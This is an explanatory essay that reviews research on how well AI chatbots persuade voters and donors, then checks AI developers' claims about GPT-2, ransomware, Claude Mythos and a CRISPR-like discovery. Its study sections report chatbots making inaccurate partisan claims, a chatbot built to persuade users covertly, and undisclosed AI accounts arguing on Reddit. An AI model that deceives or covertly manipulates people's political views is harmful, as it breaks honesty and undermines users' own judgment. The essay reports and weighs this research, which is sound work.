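A study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in Nature in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could change which candidates people preferred in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

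Rand told Scientific American that the conversations moved people "a couple of percentage points" on a 100-point scale towards the candidate the model favoured. He called this "not a huge effect" but said it was substantially larger than he would expect from campaign ads. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The largest effect was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters had no party's candidate to guide them.

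Models that didn't use evidence were less persuasive here too. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

### Chatbots compared with campaign ads

Comparing a chatbot with ads from older studies can be misleading because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore tested chatbots and an ad in the same experiment. In August 2025 they randomly assigned participants either to watch a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents, or to discuss the issue with one of four chatbots. The share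 who supported the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher after the video, and 20.3 points higher after a chatbot conversation, than among people who saw no political message.

The chatbots also argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, reducing support by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the human ad on this issue with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study. That ad had an effect of 5.9 points after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. A second experiment in November 2025 brought the total to 19,145 participants. It included newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but no ad. Anthropic's Claude was generally the most persuasive model in both experiments, and xAI's Grok generally the least.

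This is good evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive than the ads, but people also spent longer with them. A typical conversation had seven exchanges, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. Survey conditions also favour persuasion. Less than a minute of video moved support for a policy by 13.5 points in this survey, whereas Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers, had found with David Broockman that campaign contact had no effect on average in general elections.

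Chen and colleagues copied Hackenburg's instruction to use facts but did not find that it worked better overall. It reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7 and that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but those gains could have been due to chance.

They also used an AI model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes in opinion, while citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. But the chatbots may have suggested actions mostly to people who were already changing their minds. Using more facts may therefore make some models more persuasive and others less so, especially if the instruction to do so replaces something that a model does well.

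### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Altman had predicted superhuman persuasion, so a fair test needs skilled human opponents. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well as 20 experienced debaters, winning 51.2% of its contests in 100 written debates with them. But independent judges scored the debates, so the results show how well the model argued, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

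In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and world championship debaters. The experts could prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000.

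AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. They also slowed some of the AIs and limited their message length to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Difference from unrestricted AI, in points |
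|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings fell most for the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned. Across all the groups of humans and AIs in these two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The limits also made messages shorter and slower, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of claims from those of length and speed, but it shows that the AI's advantage depended on producing a lot of text quickly.

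A third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. AI beat them by 5.9 points. In the fourth, 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations to the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

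AI therefore had more than three times the canvassers' effect. This does not mean it raised three times as much money, because some people would have donated anyway. The ratio is also uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 15p difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is more reliable, with an interval of 11p to 18p.

The experiments required canvassers to type, though many are used to talking to people in person. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. They may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them. Within those limits, AI has reached the level that Altman predicted, and the evidence comes from researchers who do not work for him.

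### How much personalisation matters

Critics who warned that AI would be very persuasive were right, but many of them expected it to work by using personal information, an idea they took from advertising. Hackenburg's 2025 results suggest that denying chatbots this information would remove only about a twentieth of their effect on opinions. A campaign that knew nothing about a voter could still use a more persuasive model, choose its replies carefully or tell it to present more evidence. Anyone who wants to limit the harm therefore also needs to consider who controls a model's instructions and whether its claims are true.

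Some studies found that personalisation matters more. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written appeals matched to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in the second of two studies, but not in the first. In both studies, appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones, much as Hackenburg and Margetts had found for political messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that static messages matched to recipients' psychological traits could influence their attitudes.

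The study of voters shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of personalisation. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an analysis after the fact identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but a later experiment that included a group without personalised answers did not confirm this. The paper suggests that studies may disagree because they use different kinds of personalisation, some based on demographic data and others on people's initial opinions.

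There are also few studies of personalisation to combine. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they donated. A personalised chatbot could likewise seem more persuasive without being so.

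The small effect in Hackenburg's experiments may not hold for every kind of personal data. Those models had a short statement of the user's opinion and a few facts, while an AI company may have months of someone's private conversations. That could help a model more, but we can't assume it does.

### Changing minds and prompting action

Campaigns often want people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

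The best strategies for changing opinions were not the best for getting signatures. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points. The effects on opinions came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from people who already did.

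Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much each version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it gathered. But the two experiments compared only 15 and eight versions, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The safer conclusion is that information density explains changes in opinion better than it explains action. In the Save the Children experiment, the facts Claude used were about what a donation would achieve.

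### Paid attention, fading effects and prior opinions

In all these conversations, the AI argued openly for a position, and the researchers paid people to take part. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. If only one voter in 50 accepted such a conversation, a 10-point effect would average 0.2 points across all voters. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in all three papers that it may be hard to get this much attention outside a paid survey.

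People talk to chatbots for many reasons, and an AI might influence them without anyone intending it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. Experiments in which the AI is told to persuade people can't measure that risk.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the contest with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people from the charity experiment received another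 £1 bonus, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

The researchers argue that politeness towards the people running the study can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may still have come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

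Strong prior opinions may limit persuasion too. For the first conversations in their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten positions with moderate public support, so that opinions could move in either direction. In the debates with GPT-4, the version with personal data no longer had a statistically significant advantage on the topics where people held the strongest views, though the groups were small. But Chen and colleagues' chatbots changed many people's answers on the minimum wage, which Americans have been arguing about for years. Preferences between Harris and Trump were much harder to shift, moving by only about 2 points among people who had agreed to hear the AI's case.

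## AI persuasion in everyday use and in election campaigns

Researchers pay people to spend ten minutes letting a chatbot argue with them, but in everyday life most people use chatbots to get something done, and they can ignore a campaign that texts them. Evidence from everyday life is more limited than evidence from surveys, but so far it suggests that AI changes far fewer minds outside experiments.

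### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of influence in everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that the researchers had built for stealth persuasion. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally while the chatbot was helping a user, it argued against the user's existing view without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did the same, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

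A hypothetical user who opposes tariffs might ask why washing machines have become more expensive. The stealth chatbot would answer the question in a way that made tariffs look better than the user had thought.

Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

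Judging roughly from the size of the experiment, and assuming three equal groups, the standard error of each effect would be about 0.044 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence interval for stealth persuasion would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could narrow the interval, to about −0.01 to 0.08 if it halved the standard error. In either case, the upper end is at most a third of the effect of the overt conversation. But an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which both intervals include, is about 3 points on a question that divides people evenly, and a shift of that size would decide many close elections. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against an effect as large as those in the laboratory than against one large enough to matter politically.

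### Why the effect was so small

The average depends on how often the policy came up, and people seldom go to a chatbot to discuss economic policy. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 77% of use was for practical guidance, looking for information or writing. Of the paper's own 625 participants, all active ChatGPT users, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity.

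The average of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everybody discussed the policy with the chatbot and its hidden arguments hardly worked. It could also mean that only one person in ten discussed the policy with it and those people moved by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as in an open conversation. In that case, a company that slanted its chatbot's answers on a subject people often ask about could have a much larger effect.

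Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Other evidence supports them. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) ("AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you"), reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, fewer than 1%, were willing to talk politics with an AI.

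Some of the gap between 1 and 21 points may also come from timing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4o's effect disappeared within a month. If Velez and colleagues asked about the policy soon after the overt conversation, the conversation's effect might have fallen at that rate from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations a month later, which would still be four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

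Their conclusion is less certain for other uses of a chatbot. The stealth chatbot waited for users to raise one policy, and it always argued against what they already thought. A real operator could have the chatbot bring up the subject itself or support a candidate many users knew nothing about. Either might work better, though a chatbot that kept returning to politics would be easier to notice.

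Chatbots could also influence people without being told to, if their ordinary answers lean to one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by comparing models told to argue for a side with models that only gave information. Instructions to argue made the models much more persuasive. Ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth knowing about. This makes it less likely that a model's political lean shifts opinion during a single conversation, but it doesn't rule out a gradual effect over years of use.

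### Fears about the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, most public fears about AI concerned fake recordings and pictures, not conversations with AI. These fears had some basis, since in January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

Reviews after the elections found less AI deception than many people had expected. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 examples of AI use in elections around the world. They found that half involved no attempt to deceive, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

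Meta had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can't count fakes that nobody recognised. Neither review measured votes. The reviews are good evidence that there was no flood of convincing fakes in 2024, but they provide little evidence about chatbots that talk to voters, which few campaigns were using then.

### Text-message chatbots in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns were using such chatbots. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used one because it offered another way to make voters feel that someone was listening. The chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

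Most people who receive these texts never reply. The economist and blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes a response rate of 1.7% for one campaign. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

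| Source of the figures | Share who reply | Share of those who keep talking | Share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign, quoted by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10–20% (an hour or more) | 0.2–0.3% |
| Vector Political | 5–10% | 10–20% (ten or more texts) | 0.5–2% |

Santalucia has a reason to make the product look good, but even by his figures, at least nine people in ten don't answer. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. That is consistent with the last column if he counted only the longer exchanges.

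The people who do reply are not a random sample of voters either. Some already support the candidate, and others write back to complain, so a long conversation with someone does not prove that the chatbot can persuade them.

Some voters may also think less of a campaign for using AI to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about. In some versions, a human campaigner adapted arguments to change their opinion, and in others an AI chatbot did. People judged the contact more harshly when it aimed to persuade them and when it came from AI. They might judge a real message more or less harshly than an imagined one. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant,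 so voters there are likely to notice.

No campaign has published a field experiment testing whether the conversations changed votes. Santalucia said clients don't like to go public, partly to keep their methods secret and partly because they don't know how voters will react.

### Tadepalli's case that AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we should be able to see it working. Surveys show that AI can beat debate champions and professional canvassers, but Tadepalli says there is "no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild".

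Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily, and campaigns acknowledged that the ads were not very effective. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed minds, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

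This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. As with any ad, viewers can't question an AI-generated ad or raise objections, so its failure is little evidence of how persuasive AI is in conversation. The election result, like Procter & Gamble's sales figures, also lacks a control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

The polls can't settle the matter. Pollsters can misjudge who will turn out or have trouble reaching one party's supporters, and either problem could easily hide a half-point effect from ads. Polls would also have counted anyone who changed their mind before answering, so only very late persuasion would have shown up as a polling error. The polls are evidence against a huge late swing towards Republicans, but that was already unlikely because campaign ads of any kind have had little effect on voters' choices in general elections.

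### Foreign influence operations

Tadepalli's evidence about foreign propaganda is stronger. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including ones from Russia, China and Iran. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation has spread, so none had reached a significant real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

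These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. Suppose that a quarter of all operations are skilful enough to succeed, and that OpenAI catches 30% of those and 90% of the clumsy ones. Then one in ten of the operations it catches will be skilful, and a report on five operations will contain no successes about 59% of the time. Five failures are therefore compatible with a quarter of all operations succeeding. Several later reports with the same result would be harder to explain this way. But operators can also run an open-source model on their own computers, and OpenAI would have no record of what they did.

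OpenAI has an interest in publishing the reports, which show that it is watching for abuse, and in describing the operations as failures, which reassures people who worry about its product. Outsiders can check some of the findings, though, because the posts and the number of people who responded to them are often public.

An influence operation also can't easily reach a mass audience and stay hidden. Journalists and researchers tend to notice posts that millions of people read, and they eventually exposed Russia's 2016 campaign on Facebook and Twitter. A small operation aimed at a few hundred officials or local activists could go unnoticed for much longer.

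Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that an anonymous account with a slick one-liner has ever changed anyone's mind. This guess is reasonable but based on accounts that people recognised as fake, and if an AI account did persuade someone, that person would probably remember being persuaded by a human.

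In an experiment on Reddit, researchers from Zurich used AI accounts to debate members of the forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The researchers did not tell members that AI was writing the comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their own summary, presents the experiment as a response to warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, a later analysis of the comments, the researchers stopped the experiment after an ethical backlash, and Reddit then let the forum's moderators release an archive of them.

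The episode shows that AI accounts can take part in political arguments without the other side knowing, so a lack of visible AI persuasion is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. But members of that forum had asked strangers to argue with them, which makes them much easier to persuade than most social media users.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing their existing opinions is harder still. He thinks these obstacles will limit bad uses of AI persuasion as well as good ones, such as helping people quit smoking or give up conspiracy theories.

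Tadepalli gives a similar explanation and adds that people in studies tend to trust the AI as a source, whereas a canvasser has to get voters to listen before they shut the door.

Political scientists have long divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning, combining two survey experiments with a simulation of a real campaign. According to Simon, the paper estimates that persuading a voter would cost between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

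AI can write a message for almost nothing, but in these estimates that saves the campaign only 25% to 52%, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, whose attention is limited. A more persuasive model would still help by persuading more of the people reached. If a new model were twice as persuasive and reaching people cost the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by half, to between $24 and $38.

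AI has advanced quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but nobody is sure how far this extends to vaguer tasks, such as deciding which research to pursue. Tadepalli uses persuasion as a test case because it is a vague task on which laboratory scores can be compared with results in the world. But if chatbots fail in campaigns mainly because people ignore them, the failure is weak evidence of how well they argue. World champion debaters would also change few minds if 98% of voters never opened their texts. The comparison would be more informative if skilled humans were getting much better results than AI with the same audience and the same kind of message, but nobody has shown that they are.

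Campaigns may not have learned to use the technology yet. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI steps in only after the voter replies. AI therefore plays almost no part in the step where most contacts fail. The industry is also new. Convos, another company that sells AI texting, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half that number by July. A campaign might do better by having AI write and test many opening messages, or by offering the chatbot to people who already want information. But many voters are tired of political texts, whoever sends them. One woman in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five a day and felt "super, super annoyed".

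### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

The problem of getting voters' attention largely disappears when they start the conversation themselves. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for the American left, described a June meeting about the use of AI in California's primaries. In polling presented there, 15% of voters said they planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62% said they would use Google search, which now often puts an AI-written answer above its results. One Californian whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor uploaded it to Claude and said he had never cast a better-informed vote.

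An investor in campaign technology has a reason to describe AI as important, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters they will. But even half of that 15% would be several times the share of voters who answered an AI text message in the best case Vector Political reported as a long exchange. People in that 15% would also be asking while they decided whom to vote for.

People who monitored the chatbots' answers during the primary found that the leading models did well at listing the candidates for governor. The answers were less reliable when a model used its training data instead of searching the web. Some answers included a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential campaign but left out that the candidate was now running for governor.

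Campaigns can also influence these answers by changing the sources the models use. The models often cited local non-profit newsrooms, public Facebook posts and the state's official page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor whom the monitors followed had submitted a statement. Higher Ground Labs advises campaigns to supply such sources with accurate, detailed material. A dishonest campaign could supply false material instead, and a voter who would delete its text messages might then read its claims in a chatbot's answer.

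Nobody has measured how many votes such answers change. Velez and colleagues' result is somewhat reassuring, since even a chatbot built to mislead its users about one policy had little effect on average. But their participants already had a view of the policy, while someone looking at a list of 61 candidates may have no view of most of them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns change minds more easily in primaries and on ballot measures, and these are also the contests where voters have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help.

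## Independent tests and forecast records for AI developers' claims

Sam Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion has come true in typed conversations, though few voters let a chatbot try to persuade them. Outsiders have checked other claims about AI by running their own tests or waiting to see what happened. Both people who believed the claims and people who dismissed them got some badly wrong.

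### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several realistic paragraphs from a short prompt. It released a small version but withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would misuse the model, such as by generating fake news. Newspapers called the model too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear.

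OpenAI then published larger and larger versions over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that this "staged release" gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each version before the next. In August OpenAI published a model about half the full size. It planned to publish the rest within months, but its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* warned that malicious use of the half-size model could change the plan.

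OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. The model's text was as convincing as OpenAI had warned. In a Cornell University survey, people rated its credibility 6.91 out of 10 on average. But the half-size model, which anyone could already download, had scored 6.72, so the last three months of delay had done very little to hinder anyone who wanted to produce fake text.

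OpenAI was therefore right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it feared had not appeared. It admitted that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model without its help. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice, saying the field would one day need examples of how to handle more dangerous research.

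Etzioni's doubt was fair for 2019. But OpenAI had also predicted that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. By 2024, covert operations from several countries were using ChatGPT, though the first ones OpenAI caught reached almost nobody. Concluding from GPT-2 that text generators would stay harmless meant making a forecast about later models from evidence about an early one.

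### The AI ransomware paper

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues said in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-Driven". Two of the four worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, which sells protection against cyberattacks.

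The trade press repeated the number. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of 2,800 attacks. Sivesind added, "This statistic isn't theoretical," then described AI systems that ran whole campaigns, from reconnaissance to extortion.

Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, who track ransomware gangs professionally, then ridiculed the paper, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. Hutchins said that the paper counted an attack as using AI if the gang behind it was known to use AI for anything, and never explained how its researchers knew. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that critics also found that the paper included malware that had been inactive for years.

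A count of that kind can greatly overstate AI's role. Suppose ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of the gangs have each used a chatbot once, to translate an email. Counting by gang counts 800 of the 1,000 attacks, or 80%, as AI-driven, although AI contributed to only eight.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper that autumn and gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title. Beaumont said that Safe Security had been using the paper to promote its AI product, and that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on the company's advisory board, which the paper did not disclose. Readers who saw MIT's name on the cover had reason to think someone independent had checked the number, but MIT researchers had written the claim with Safe Security.

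Beaumont's evidence was better than the paper's. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him saying that the firms who clean up after attacks keep finding the same familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. But he also said that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". In August 2025 Anthropic had reported catching a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it online for $400 to $1,200. One seller is far from 80% of attacks, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that it watches for abuse, but the case does count against Beaumont's flat denial.

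### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. Altman called this fear-based marketing, and *Against credulous AI hype* suggested the model might simply not be ready. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for a security business owned by Airbus, Jowers (2026) predicted that enthusiasm would give way to "a sobering reality check", as it had with earlier kinds of machine learning.

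The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It had been giving AI models the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors without guessing at Anthropic's motives, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", mainly in attacks that require many steps in sequence.

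The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which an attacker has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it took over in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May AISI tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

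Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. Completing a 32-step attack even once is harder to explain by luck, because the model has to complete every step.

The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no monitoring to raise an alarm. The Decoder concluded that nobody yet knew how Mythos would perform against real defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said the same evaluation showed that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". That could be true, but AISI didn't test the model on a hardened network.

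These results are evidence against the suggestion that Anthropic was building excitement for a model that didn't work. They also surprised the testers. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

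The tests can't show why Anthropic held the model back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later listed the delay among decisions that had cost it money for the sake of safety, and conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A model can be dangerous even if its developer benefits from the publicity. Since a competitor had similar abilities within weeks, the delay could have given defenders only a little time to fix their software.

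Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* in late October that testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important recent break-ins, so there had been no major damage, though he expected that to change. The lack of damage is weaker evidence about Mythos than the lack of misuse was about GPT-2. Anyone could download the smaller versions of GPT-2 while OpenAI looked for abuse, whereas Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which may partly explain the lack of damage.

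In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. It also misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research problem, made poor choices about which results mattered. METR judged the advance "roughly on-trend" and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The original claim therefore still holds up for hacking, but anyone who took Mythos as a sign that AI could already replace researchers went beyond that claim.

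### The CRISPR-like system

Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. According to the company, the system first showed up as an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses.

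Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had been discussing with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

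Mestre's complaint supports the biological finding, because in saying that his team had already found the pattern, he is also saying that it exists. The two groups may well have found it separately, as often happens in science, in which case each finding confirms the other. If the Copenhagen work did somehow reach Claude, the second finding adds much less support.

It is less clear how much of the discovery was Claude's. If biologists told the agents which viruses to examine and what to look for, the search showed that AI can go through a database very quickly, which is useful but less significant than making a discovery unaided. The agents' instructions and a dated record of the Copenhagen team's work would resolve much of this uncertainty.

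The comparison with CRISPR also implied more than anyone had shown. CRISPR is famous for what people can do with it, and in early October nobody yet knew what the new system did.

### What the sceptics say about ability and the economy

AI sceptics disagree with one another almost as much as with the companies. The newsletter Understanding AI describes some who consider the technology "practically useless", but the best-known sceptical books and essays make more specific arguments.

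In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of quite different products. They call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" that put together plausible sentences without understanding them. They expect employers to use such products as an excuse to cut staff and make the remaining jobs worse, and governments to offer them to poor people in place of doctors and teachers. In their view, promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both distract from these harms.

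The part about jobs and services does not depend on the technology working well, since a hospital that replaces nurses with a chatbot does more harm if the chatbot is bad. The part about text is about what happens inside a model, not how useful its output is.

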